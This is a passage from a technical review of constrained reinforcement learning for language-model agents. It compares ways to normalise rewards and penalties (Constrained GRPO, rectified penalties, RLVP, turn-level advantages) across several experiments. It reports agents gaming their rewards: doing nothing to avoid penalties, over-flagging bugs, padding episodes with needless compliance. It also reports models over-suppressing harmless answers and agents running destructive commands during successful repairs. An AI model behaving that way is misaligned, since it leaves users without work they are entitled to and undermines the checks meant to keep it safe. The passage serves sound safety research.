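| Rollouts | Reward | Violation | Advantage, combined first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 clean successes | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | +0.69 |
| 1 success with a violation | 1 | 1 | −0.77 | −0.82 |
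| 4 clean failures | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.31 |

If we combine the reward and the violation penalty before normalising, a clean success scores 0.5 and everything else scores 0, with a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.24. The violating success then gets an advantage of −0.77, the same as a failure. The effective weights are 1.03 on the reward and 0.68 on the violation, although the designer set them to be equal.

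If we normalise the rewards and violations separately, the reward becomes +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. The violations have a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so the one rollout with a violation gets +2.65 and every other rollout gets −0.38. The success with the violation ends up with 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2.65 = −0.82, and each failure ends up with 0.5 × (−1) − 0.5 × (−0.38) = −0.31.

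Within a single group, combining first preserves the ratio between the weights the designer chose. With equal weights, a violation lowers the advantage by as much as a success raises it. The problem appears when comparing groups. In a group without violations, S is λ_R·R, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ_R, so a reward weight of 0.01 produces the same update as a weight of 0.99. The violation weight cancels in the same way in a group where every rollout succeeds and one violates, so the violator's advantage is −2.65 however small λ_C is. The multiplier can therefore move up and down without changing the strength of either update. With separate normalisation and a λ_C of 0.01, the violator's advantage would be about −0.03.

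When every rollout in a group contains a violation, neither method penalises the violations, and nor does a fixed λ. The multiplier still rises, because it depends on the average cost. Under separate normalisation, this shrinks the reward's weight, so these groups give less reinforcement to violations that earn task reward. If the algorithm combines reward and cost before normalising, λ_R cancels and these groups still train the agent on task reward at full strength.

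Separate normalisation introduces its own distortion by magnifying rare violations. A lone violator in a group of G rollouts gets a Z_C of √(G − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64, whereas four violators in a group of eight get 1 each. In the example, the penalty for a violation is 1.51 times the credit for a success, despite the equal weights. This may be welcome when the violation is serious, but it also magnifies false alarms from a learned judge. *TRiMS* (2026), a method for training models to reason more briefly, encountered the same problem with rare successes. When only one answer in a group is right, the small standard deviation inflates the advantages and makes training unstable. TRiMS therefore divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch.

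*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed normalising each reward separately when training with several. It proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between each reward and an advantage computed by combining the rewards before normalising is that reward's standard deviation divided by the total's, so rewards that vary more dominate. A violation that occurs in 1% of rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.10, against 0.50 for a success that occurs in half of them. In one experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. Ordinary GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60, and one of its outputs avoided difficult Japanese words because it contained no Japanese. With separate normalisation,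 both scores rose slightly.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that combining rewards before normalising them also discards information. With two rollouts and two rewards, a rollout that beats the other on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that beats it on only one. Their method normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and normalises the sum across the batch. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to call tools, their method scored higher than GRPO on both correct calls and correct format over five runs.

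Liu and colleagues also found that if one objective is much easier than the others, the model tends to pursue it whatever its weight. An agent can easily avoid violations by doing nothing, so this can lead it into the inaction trap. They recommend giving the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a set level. The practical notes in *What Broke & Why* (2026) reach a similar conclusion from failed runs. None of four GDPO variants beat an existing reward that counted secondary terms only if the answer was correct. The notes attribute the plain version's failure to five separately normalised rewards diluting the signal for correctness. One of the other runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weak evidence against separate normalisation itself.

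### Results on a grid, in driving and in mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first compared the two calculations on a 10 × 10 grid, where a small neural network had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. They set both limits at 1% and trained for 512,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. Combining before normalising drove both violation rates close to zero early on and kept them there, even though the learned multipliers were small. With separate normalisation, training was more stable, and the violation rates rose towards the limit as the multipliers fell.

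A second test with fixed weights shows the same loss of control. When reward and penalty were combined before normalisation, a lava weight of 0.01 cut lava visits nearly to their minimum, as expected if normalisation cancels the weight in groups where every rollout reaches the goal. With separate normalisation, lava visits changed gradually with the weight, and the agent reached the goal more often. The agent also used up the permitted violations, so a designer who sets d at 1% should expect a violation rate of about 1%, not zero.

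In the driving experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read images and wrote out a planned path for the next four seconds. After its supervised fine-tuning, Girgis and colleagues trained it with separate 1% limits on collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. The reward combined progress, comfort and similar measures. They tested it on difficult scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, which gives an overall score of zero to any scene with such a violation.

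| | No at-fault collision | Stayed in drivable area | Progress | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | .953 | .789 | .836 | .651 | .444 |
| GRPO on the overall score | .897 | .800 | .944 | .612 | .381 |
| GRPO, fixed tuned weights, normalised separately | .932 | .765 | .890 | .623 | .385 |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | .955 | .887 | .868 | .743 | .436 |
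| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | .957 | .928 | .796 | .774 | .516 |
| PPO with a multiplier | .986 | .891 | .721 | .737 | .536 |

The first four columns of figures are for real scenes. In the synthetic scenes, the car starts in a bad position or facing the wrong way, so that it has to recover.

Constrained GRPO with separate normalisation had the best overall score on real scenes, but it caused a collision in 4.3% of them and left the drivable area in 7.2%, when the limit for each was 1%. On the synthetic scenes, these rates were 14.7% and 17.0%. Reinforcement learning barely changed the collision rate on real scenes. Most of the gain came from staying on the road, though the model made somewhat less progress. PPO with a multiplier did better on the synthetic scenes but needed a value network as large as the policy.

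The second row is relevant to SCOPE's reward, which multiplies completion by safety. The overall NAVSIM score is also a product, and training directly on it lowered the model's overall score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the loss of signal whenever any factor is zero.

The multipliers behaved differently during training under the two calculations. When the terms were combined first, the weight on the drivable area rose almost to its maximum and the reward's weight fell almost to zero, yet the model never met the limit and kept increasing its progress. With separate normalisation, the model got better at staying on the road within about 1,000 steps. When it got worse at avoiding collisions around step 2,500, the weight moved from the drivable area to collisions.

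In the mathematics experiment, the main reward was for short answers to school problems, and correctness was one of the constraints, which prevents the model from earning reward with short, wrong answers. An agent designer could guard against the inaction trap in the same way, by requiring a minimum rate of task success alongside the limit on violations.

| Correct answers | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
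|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum required in training | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Constrained GRPO, combined first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised separately | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| PPO with a multiplier | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

All the constrained models met the minimum on the training problems but missed it on the test problems. The multiplier responds only to violations during training, so a limit that holds there can fail on new tasks.

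Girgis and colleagues lowered the correctness requirement for smaller models because a limit that a model can't meet can stop training. The weight on that constraint keeps rising, which leaves less weight for everything else. They list choosing feasible limits as an open problem.

### Robot arms and clinical agents

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies Constrained GRPO to robot arms that must move objects without touching obstacles. The policy trains inside a learned video model, which predicts what the camera would see after each action, so collisions during training cause no damage. One classifier rates progress in the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. A trajectory's contact score is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. The advantage is the reward minus a multiplier times the contact score, with both normalised within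 groups of 16 trajectories.

On the simulated tasks used for training, the robot trained with Constrained GRPO completed 53.25% without a collision, compared with 39.00% for the starting model and 45.00% for SafeVLA, an earlier constrained method. With the obstacles moved to new positions, Constrained GRPO and SafeVLA were about level, at 49.62% and 49.50%. Overall task success in training conditions also rose, from 52.12% to 64.50%, probably because collisions tend to make these tasks harder. In 11.25% of these attempts, the robot completed the task but still had a collision, which is about one in six of its successes.

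The adaptive multiplier contributed little to this. On the one task where the researchers tested it, fixing the multiplier changed safe completion from 48% to 46% and raised task success from 60% to 68%. The starting value mattered far more. Safe completion was 38% when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and at the chosen step size the multiplier can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a bad starting value takes a long time to correct. At the selected checkpoint, the average predicted cost was 0.101, well under the limit. *SafeDojo* cautions that, because the cost is a prediction, this does not show that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

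None of these experiments trained a language agent that uses tools over several turns. The driving model produces a single plan, the mathematics model gives a single answer, and the other two policies move through a grid or control an arm. All of them assign costs to whole trajectories, which also penalises the useful steps in an attempt that commits a violation. Girgis and colleagues say their analysis extends to costs for individual actions. RLVP handles those costs with a separate channel.

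*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. Its agent plays a family doctor who questions a simulated patient, orders examinations and tests, and then either treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. The safety costs cover both missed and unnecessary referrals, so an agent can't satisfy the limits by referring everyone. Untrained models tend to err towards one or the other. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 67.2% of the referrals it should have made, while Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3% but failed to manage 71.8% of the patients it should have treated itself. Chen and colleagues report that Constrained GRPO did better than unconstrained reinforcement learning but remained far from clinically acceptable safety.

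### What a limit on the average permits

A limit on the average doesn't constrain any particular attempt. An agent could meet a 1% limit by violating at random in one attempt out of a hundred, or by violating every time on one kind of task that makes up 1% of the work. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe safety compensation, a related problem that arises when costs can be negative. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They started with a model that met such a limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and further training under the same limit didn't make it safer. They instead replace every negative cost with zero before averaging, so the average in the example becomes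 2.5 and the penalty stays on until no answer is unsafe.

A policy may violate its constraints while the multiplier λ is still adapting, which matters if training takes place on real systems (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, textbook, 2026). Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the standard guarantees of safety and near-optimal reward for Lagrangian training hold only on average over the course of training. The policy may swing back and forth across the limit, and developers cannot deploy the average of all the large models that training produced.

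That objection doesn't apply to every Lagrangian method. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) proves bounds on the lost reward and excess cost of the policy its algorithm returns. But the algorithm learns from fixed sets of preferences between single answers, so the proof doesn't cover GRPO on multi-turn tasks. The paper also explains that researchers settle for a limit on the average because a limit on every possible response is hard to enforce when training a neural network.

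Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit:

maximise J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

This is called a rectified penalty. They prove that if no reward exceeds R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal policy for this objective has an average cost of at most d + ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy that respects the limit. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would lose more than λε, which is at least R_max, so its total would be negative. A policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so it would do better. This last step assumes rewards are never negative. If they can go as low as −R_max, the same argument requires a λ of at least 2R_max/ε.

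For a task reward between 0 and 1, the theorem needs a λ of 100 to guarantee a violation rate no more than one percentage point above d. When violations count as 0 or 1 and d is zero, the rectified penalty equals Shen's fixed penalty. At Shen's λ of 1, the theorem guarantees only that the violation rate is no higher than 100%. Shen's condition, which compares λ with the gap in reward, gives a much stronger result for tasks where the gap is known.

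The guarantee also applies to the optimal policy, which training may not find. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that it, too, holds only on average. In Peng's example with costs of −10 and 5, their penalty is zero because they rectify the average cost, which is below the limit. Peng and colleagues instead rectify each cost before averaging.

Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate λ by experiment, without calculating R_max. When λ was between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, remained unsafe. At 30, their cost model rated every answer safe, but helpfulness dropped sharply because the trained model also suppressed harmless borderline answers.

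They also replaced the model that measures harm, and tested the two changes separately. Human reviewers judged the resulting answers:

| Harm measured by | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cost model | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Earlier cost model | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New cost model | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New cost model | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

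The penalty alone raised safety by 6 points and the new cost model alone by 11, but together they raised it by almost 30. In a separate test, the earlier cost model labelled 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and changing the objective cannot make up for a cost signal that penalises so many harmless answers.

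## A penalty on the offending action: RLVP

RLVP, which appeared in July 2026, applies the penalty to the tokens of the offending action instead of to the whole attempt. Penalising single actions is an older idea that researchers first tried on agents that played text adventure games.

### Early experiments in text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) marked every place in the source code of 25 adventure games by the 1980s company Infocom where the player does something morally significant. They rated the degree of significance from 1 to 3, with theft at 2 and murder at 3. In expert players' walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent trained only on points would learn to take immoral actions.

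Hendrycks and colleagues compared two ways of discouraging immoral actions in a Q-learning agent. Such an agent estimates the reward Q(s, a) that will follow action a in situation s, and prefers actions with high estimates. One method subtracted 0.5 from the reward after each immoral action. The other subtracted 10 from an immoral action's Q-value when the agent chose what to do, which in practice banned the action. To recognise immoral actions, they used either their own annotations or a language model trained on everyday moral judgements, which was right on only 63.4% of a hard test set.

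| | Immorality per episode | Game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, language model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, language model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Ban, annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

With perfect detection, the reward penalty removed 60% of the immorality and the ban removed almost all of it. Neither seemed to reduce performance much, but these agents completed less than 4% of a game, so they had little performance to lose. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, score 14.12 on immorality.

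MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark from 2023, has 134 games in which the player chooses from a list of options, with labels for deception, killing, power-seeking and other harms. Its "artificial conscience" lowers an action's estimated value during training:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ · 1[f(s, a) > γ]

Here f is a model's score for how harmful the action is, and the last factor is 1 if that score exceeds a threshold γ and 0 otherwise. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on ten of the games. The agent trained on points alone earned 29.67% of the available points and committed 62% more violations than an agent choosing at random. With the conscience, it earned 27.65% of the points and committed 6% more violations than the random agent. The conscience therefore removed most of the excess violations while reducing the points earned by about 7%.

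Mujtaba and colleagues chose to leave the trained agent unchanged and mix in a classifier's preferences each time it selected an action. With equal weight on both, violations fell to the random agent's level, but the agent earned only 15.6% of the points. When the classifier had full control, steering an agent away from killing made it kill half as often as the random agent, but such agents earned no more points on average than the random agent. Agents steered away from killing also tended to deceive more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative. A designer who penalises one violation should check whether others become more common.

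The agents are now language models that write their own commands and are trained with policy gradients. Moral rewards have had only limited use in their training. *MoralReason* (2025) describes the field as very new, with earlier work confined to small game-theoretic scenarios. More of the recent work concerns stated rules and procedures. For example, *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) presents 4,128 scenarios that test whether language-model agents follow procedure when somebody invokes authority or urgency. A program can check many such rules, and RLVP depends on these checks.

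### How RLVP assigns the penalty

The case that motivated RLVP is an agent that makes phone calls for its user. It should not keep calling somebody who doesn't answer, should respect business hours, and must complete any required authentication. Breaking these rules often makes success look more likely, so the agent can't learn them from an outcome reward. Each call also costs money and may be impossible to undo, so it is important for the agent to learn from few attempts.

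Training with RLVP goes as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task several times, as in ordinary GRPO.
2. A rule engine, which is a fixed program, compares each action with the state and history just before it. Overwriting a file that the agent has never read breaks a rule, and so does submitting a change that it hasn't tested.
3. The tokens of a violating action receive −λ.
4. The tokens of an action that meets an obligation, such as running the tests after an edit, receive a progress credit of +β. RLVP calls this a fulfilment credit.
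5. The final result still earns its outcome reward, which GRPO turns into one advantage for all tokens of the attempt.
6. The training code normalises the outcome scores and the rule scores separately, so that neither distorts the other's weight, and then adds them token by token.

In the example of the four repair attempts, suppose that A and C followed a rule to back up the program before changing it. Suppose also that the penalty is 1.5 and the credit is 0.5 after normalisation.

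| Rollout | Ordinary steps | Backup | Destructive command |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean success | +1 | +1.5 | – |
| B: corrupt success | +1 | – | −0.5 |
| C: clean failure | −1 | −0.5 | – |
| D: failure with violation | −1 | – | −2.5 |

B's diagnosis and patch keep their +1, and only the destructive command becomes less likely among B's steps. C's mistakes stay at −1. By comparison, a penalty of 2 on the whole attempt gave every step of B −0.45 and C's mistakes +0.45.

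The command's own advantage still turns negative only if the penalty exceeds B's outcome advantage. The normalised penalty must therefore be above 1 in this group, or above 1.73 if B had been the only success. But if D also ran the command, their outcome advantages would cancel, and any penalty would make the command less likely.

RLVP solves credit assignment only for actions that a rule covers. For example, C's sensible diagnosis still gets −1, and any pointless action by A still gets +1.

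Attaching the scores to tokens also made learning faster. In simulated file-management tasks with several stages, the agent needed about twice as many episodes to reach the target success rate when the researchers added the same penalties and credits to the attempt's total reward instead.

### Learning when every attempt succeeds or fails

GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so an extra signal is useful if it creates differences that the outcome reward lacks. RLVP's researchers express this with the variance of a combined reward. Let O be the outcome of an attempt, Φ its score on the rules, and β the weight on that score. The variance of O + βΦ within a group is

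Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, O is constant, so the first and last terms are zero and only β²Var(Φ) remains. Suppose all four repair attempts succeed and only B runs a destructive command. If Φ is −1 for B and 0 for the others, and the weight is 1, the variance is 0.19, compared with zero under outcome-only training.

The penalty supplies this variance only while some attempts break the rule and others don't. This is usually the case early in training, because the agent makes avoidable mistakes often but not always. Credit for partial progress supplies variance only if attempts reach different intermediate stages, which is a harder condition to meet.

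RLVP keeps the two signals separate, which matters because a negative covariance can cancel their variances when they are added. Suppose that, in a group of four attempts, the two successful repairs used a destructive command and the two failed attempts did not. The outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the rule scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0. Each variance is 0.25 and the covariance is −0.25, so with a weight of 1 the total variance is zero. Every attempt earns a combined reward of zero, so GRPO learns nothing, even though the group contains two violations and two failures. In separate channels, the successful patches keep their positive advantage while the destructive commands lose theirs.

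A software repair experiment tests RLVP on bugs so hard that the agent, an 8-billion-parameter model, fixed practically none of them. When trained on outcomes alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per episode throughout training. RLVP penalised it for repeating a failed command or editing without testing, and credited it for running tests and making checkable edits. In two runs with RLVP, productive actions rose to 6.5 and 11.4 per episode, and the penalised behaviours fell towards zero.

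The researchers acknowledge that part of that rise occurs by construction, because the credit rewards some of the actions being counted. The agent still fixed no bugs. The experiment shows that rule scores can change behaviour when the outcome reward provides no gradient, but not that the new behaviour leads to success.

### Results on TerminalBench and controlled tasks

RLVP's strongest result on a realistic task comes from TerminalBench, where an agent administers systems by typing terminal commands. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with five random seeds.

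| Average per episode | Outcome reward only | RLVP |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell by 82%, even though the agent took about three times as many productive actions. It committed roughly one violation for every 20 productive actions, while the agent trained on outcomes committed nearly one for each.

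Both success rates are very low, so it is hard to judge how much the penalty reduces performance. RLVP describes the rates as equal in its summary of results. The drop from 12.2% to 9.7% is only 2.5 percentage points, but that is about a fifth of the successes. The same penalty might not reduce the success rate of an agent that normally completes 80% of its tasks, or it might reduce it a good deal. The safe-completion rate also can't be worked out from these averages.

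In controlled tasks where the researchers could make success common, agents trained only on outcomes broke a rule in nearly every episode. Agents trained with the full RLVP recipe had a high success rate and almost no violations. Besides the penalty, the recipe includes the credit for compliant actions, a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and annealing, or phasing out the rule scores once the agent complies.

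The researchers started from the outcome reward and added the other parts of the recipe one at a time, training each version with five seeds. Only the complete version was reliable across seeds. Without the credit, the agent learned to comply more slowly and less stably. The result supports the combination, so a designer who copies only the penalty should not expect the same success rate.

### A penalty alone leads to inaction

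RLVP summarises its findings in four design rules. The penalty should target something that a program can verify and that does not itself decide the outcome. The outcome reward should stay in place. The penalty should come with a credit for the compliant action. The agent must be able to reach the compliant behaviour but not to game the check.

The penalty needs an outcome reward alongside it, because an agent whose only reward is −λ for each violation can get the best possible total, zero, by doing nothing. The researchers confirmed this in theorem proving with Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. They penalised Qwen3-30B for each proof step that returned an error, without crediting progress or rewarding finished proofs. Success fell to practically zero on all three seeds. The easiest way for the agent to avoid errors was not to attempt the proof.

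Adding a credit for progress to the penalty on failed proof steps did not reliably prevent collapse. Training with both collapsed on two seeds and reached full success on the third, while three reward schemes without any penalty did not collapse on any seed. Failed steps are a normal part of looking for a proof, so the penalty discouraged the search. A credit can prevent collapse when the penalty is badly chosen, but choosing a better action to penalise is safer.

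An outcome reward prevents the inaction trap only if it is large enough. Suppose success earns 1, each violation costs λ, and the agent succeeds with probability p while committing v violations on average. An attempt then earns p − λv on average, so doing nothing is better whenever

λ > p/v

The outcome-trained agent on TerminalBench had p = 0.122 and v = 3.71. If a designer subtracted λ from its total reward for each violation, any λ above about 0.03 would make its average attempt score worse than doing nothing. The agent might learn to commit fewer violations before it learned to do nothing, but it would have an incentive to do nothing from the beginning. This incentive especially affects agents with low success rates.

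Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) measured a closely related threshold in *Honesty Is a Race*. Their models could choose a safe answer that always earned a reward of b, such as "I don't know" on a school mathematics problem, or make an attempt that earned r if it was right. An attempt earns more on average when pr > b, where p is the chance of getting it right. In seven experimental conditions, no run that started above this threshold ended with the model no longer making attempts.

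Below the threshold, the outcome depended on whether attempts improved before the safe answer replaced them. When a checker rewarded only correct attempts, some runs slightly below the threshold avoided collapse. In a control condition, attempts received the same average reward at the start, but it was assigned at random, so improving brought no extra reward, and every control run below the threshold collapsed.

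Bottman and Oblomkov first gave the model a large reward for attempts, which raised its success rate, and then reduced the reward. On a logic task, this kept the model making attempts in at least 67% of the relevant cases, compared with at most 47% when it trained with the smaller reward from the start. By analogy, a designer could begin with a small violation penalty and raise it as the agent becomes more capable, though neither work tests this.

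Rewarding the right behaviour too much also causes problems. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two coding models to find bugs, and when the reward for a confirmed bug was three times the break-even amount, both models called about half of all correct programs buggy. RLVP's agents had a milder version of this problem in the multi-stage file tasks. If the rule scores stayed on after an agent had mastered a task, it drifted towards long episodes full of unnecessary compliance. Annealing the scores prevented this.

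Not every system pairs each penalty with a credit. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) describes a step-level guard that only penalises, because its designers feared that agents would exploit any reward for single steps. The guard penalises, among other things, repeated commands, commands that do nothing, and intermediate turns in which the agent takes no action, so idling through extra turns also lowers its reward. The guard is one of several reward levels, so the agent never trains on it alone.

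### Generic rules in customer service

Whether a rule suited the task mattered as much as whether a program could check it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on τ-bench's airline tasks and compared outcome-only training with training under three sets of rules.

Generic rules, such as confirming before a risky call, made training collapse within a few iterations. An agent can avoid breaking such a rule by never making risky calls, but most airline tasks require changing a booking. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures did better. One required the agent to look up a reservation before modifying it, which it has to do anyway to modify it correctly. With early annealing, these rules no longer caused a collapse.

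Another set of rules covered the content of the policy, for instance by forbidding changes to basic-economy tickets and the use of payment methods missing from the customer's profile. Its best iterations almost matched the peak of outcome-only training, but no set of rules beat outcome-only training on average. The rules can establish that a change is permitted, but the agent still has to work out which permitted change the customer wants. A rule that determined this would have to contain the task's answer.

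These results are hard to reconcile with the advice to penalise outcome-neutral actions. Following the generic rules neither helped nor prevented success, and the researchers blame the rules' failure on this neutrality. Yet they recommend neutral rules on the phone-call and terminal tasks.

A better dividing line may be how easily the agent can find an attempt that both complies and succeeds. Waiting for business hours leaves the rest of a phone call unchanged. On τ-bench, a weak agent found it much easier to avoid the risky tool call than to make it properly. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. It also compares training rewards, so it doesn't show how much each set of rules reduced violations.

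### Compliant actions that the agent never tries

A credit can reinforce an action only if the agent sometimes takes it. To test this limit, the researchers built a task in which the agent must write to a protected file. It first has to read an access-control file and request permission. If it skips either step, the write reports success but changes nothing.

The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended at zero success, including the one with credits, because the model never earned the credit for reading the file. A single demonstration, which a program generated from the rule, raised success on held-out tasks to 100%.

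Many real permission systems similarly include a step that an agent would have no reason to discover by trial and error. Before training, a designer can test for this problem with little compute by sampling some attempts and counting how often the compliant action occurs. If the count is zero, raising β won't help.

### The model as its own critic

When nobody can write a rule to detect violations, a designer might ask a model to identify them. RLVP tested this with the agent's own model as the critic, in simulated consumer-service tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter agent almost always failed. It compared the critic with a fixed program that applied the same penalty, using three seeds for each.

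| Source of the penalty | Flags that were correct | Violations found | Violations per episode | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | 100% | 100% | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that changes with the agent | 94% | 100% | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 94% | 100% | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The critic flagged every violation, but training on its flags achieved nothing. Freezing the critic made no difference, so changes to it during training did not cause the failure. The researchers attribute the failure to false positives, since about 6% of the critic's flags were on compliant actions.

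The paper also describes the fixed program as decisive on every seed, which overstates the result. The program's mean success of 0.33, with a standard deviation of 0.47, is what three seeds give if one succeeds completely and the other two fail completely. The program did better than the critic on average, but it was unreliable.

It is also surprising that an error rate of only 6% would cause complete failure. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B to write code while randomly reversing the test results for entire groups of attempts. The average validation reward stayed within one percentage point of training without noise when 20% of groups were reversed, and within about two points when 30% were. Reversing a whole group flips the sign of its advantages, but the average update still points in the right direction as long as fewer than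 half the groups are reversed.

Errors on individual attempts did more damage than errors on whole groups. At a rate of 10%, individual errors lowered the best validation reward from 0.900 to 0.864, while group errors lowered it only to 0.891. The model still learned well in both cases, having started at 0.487.

The pattern of errors may explain the difference. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that reward a bad response can stop it or make it collapse if the model learns to trigger them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) likewise found that the overall error rate does not predict which of these outcomes will occur. But RLVP's critic penalised good actions rather than rewarding bad ones, which in the survey's terms is a false negative.

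Such mistakes could still make training fail if they fell mainly on the one compliant action that the task requires. Outcome rewards would not offset them, because nearly every attempt failed. The experiment doesn't distinguish this problem from other weaknesses of the critic. Adding wrong flags to the fixed program, first at random and then on particular actions, would test whether 6% is enough to make training fail.

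Recall was perfect in this domain but not in others. Even when given the rules, the critic missed almost all violations of those that depend on earlier steps, such as a rule that the agent must read a file before overwriting it. Larger critics did no better.

On the τ-bench airline tasks, the critic was useful for diagnosis. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) for predicting which attempts would fail despite breaking no rule was 0.63, compared with 0.23 for the programmed policy rules. But when the same critic was used as a training signal, the agent's reward fell from 0.01 to 0.00, while outcome-only training raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. This is a reason to test a learned judge in training before relying on it there, even if it does well on a fixed set of transcripts. The result doesn't establish that all learned judges fail, because these critics were small models judging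 their own work.

### Limitations and the cost of writing rules

RLVP's best evidence of reduced harm on a real task comes from an agent that rarely succeeds, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers expect the benefit to persist in capable agents, since the penalty creates differences between attempts whatever the outcome, but they haven't tested this. In the 30-billion-parameter theorem-proving experiment, the exact figures varied too much between seeds, so they rely only on the pattern of which rewards survive. They also didn't train on live phone calls, where a large controlled experiment would have been impractical. They expect the mechanism to carry over, but not the size of the improvement.

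They also had to identify the penalised actions by hand, and list automatic discovery as an open problem. One of their experiments suggests that this work can be reduced. In the multi-stage file tasks, they replaced all the handwritten rules with three general ones, based only on the environment's error codes and a label for whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or finishes. Training was almost as efficient. But that environment was well structured, and a shell command that can do almost anything would be much harder to label.

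*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a penalty that needs no rules about particular actions. The agent loses a fixed amount of reward whenever the environment repeats an observation from earlier in the episode. If every action with an unmet precondition produces the same error message, the agent loses reward for each such mistake after the first, whichever action caused it. It thus learns to check preconditions in general.

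This works only when the environment reports the failure. It would miss the blocked write to RLVP's protected file, because the environment reports that write as successful. It would also miss a destructive command that succeeds, since deleting a directory for the first time produces an observation the agent hasn't seen before. Someone still has to write rules that forbid actions like that.

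## Advantages computed turn by turn: GiGPO, MT-GRPO and ProAS

RLVP penalises only the offending action, even when an earlier step made the violation likely. Algorithms that compute a separate advantage for each turn can assign part of the penalty to that earlier step. Researchers designed most of them to help agents finish long tasks. The experiments on GiGPO, MT-GRPO, ProAS, iStar and the calibration of negative advantages in search agents measured only task success. MONA, which excludes later reward by design, is the only method here whose developers tested it on unwanted behaviour. For the others, we have to work out from their formulas how they would handle a violation penalty.

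### How far back a penalty reaches

The usual score for a single step is its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

A penalty of λ at step t lowers the return at step t by λ and the return at step t − k by γᵏλ, where γ ≤ 1 is the discount factor. It does not change the returns at later steps.

Suppose the corrupt success B reads a log, deletes a directory, patches the program and passes the tests. The deletion receives a penalty of 0.5, passing the tests receives a reward of 1, and γ is 1. The returns for the four turns are then 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The patch keeps its full credit, which it would lose if the penalty applied to the whole attempt. But reading the log loses as much credit as deleting the directory.

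That blame is undeserved, because reading the log didn't contribute to the deletion. It would be deserved if the first step had been to obtain administrator credentials that were needed for the deletion but not for the repair. The blame should depend on whether the earlier action changed the probability of the violation. If it didn't, the alternatives to it lead to the same penalty on average, so comparing it with them cancels the blame over many rollouts. In a group of eight rollouts, a harmless step can still look bad by chance.

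With discounting, a penalty counts less against steps further before it. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.5 lowers the return of a step ten turns earlier by only 0.17. This works well if the cause is usually close to the violation, but in some tasks the decisive mistake comes early. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push may make the level unsolvable long before the attempt ends.

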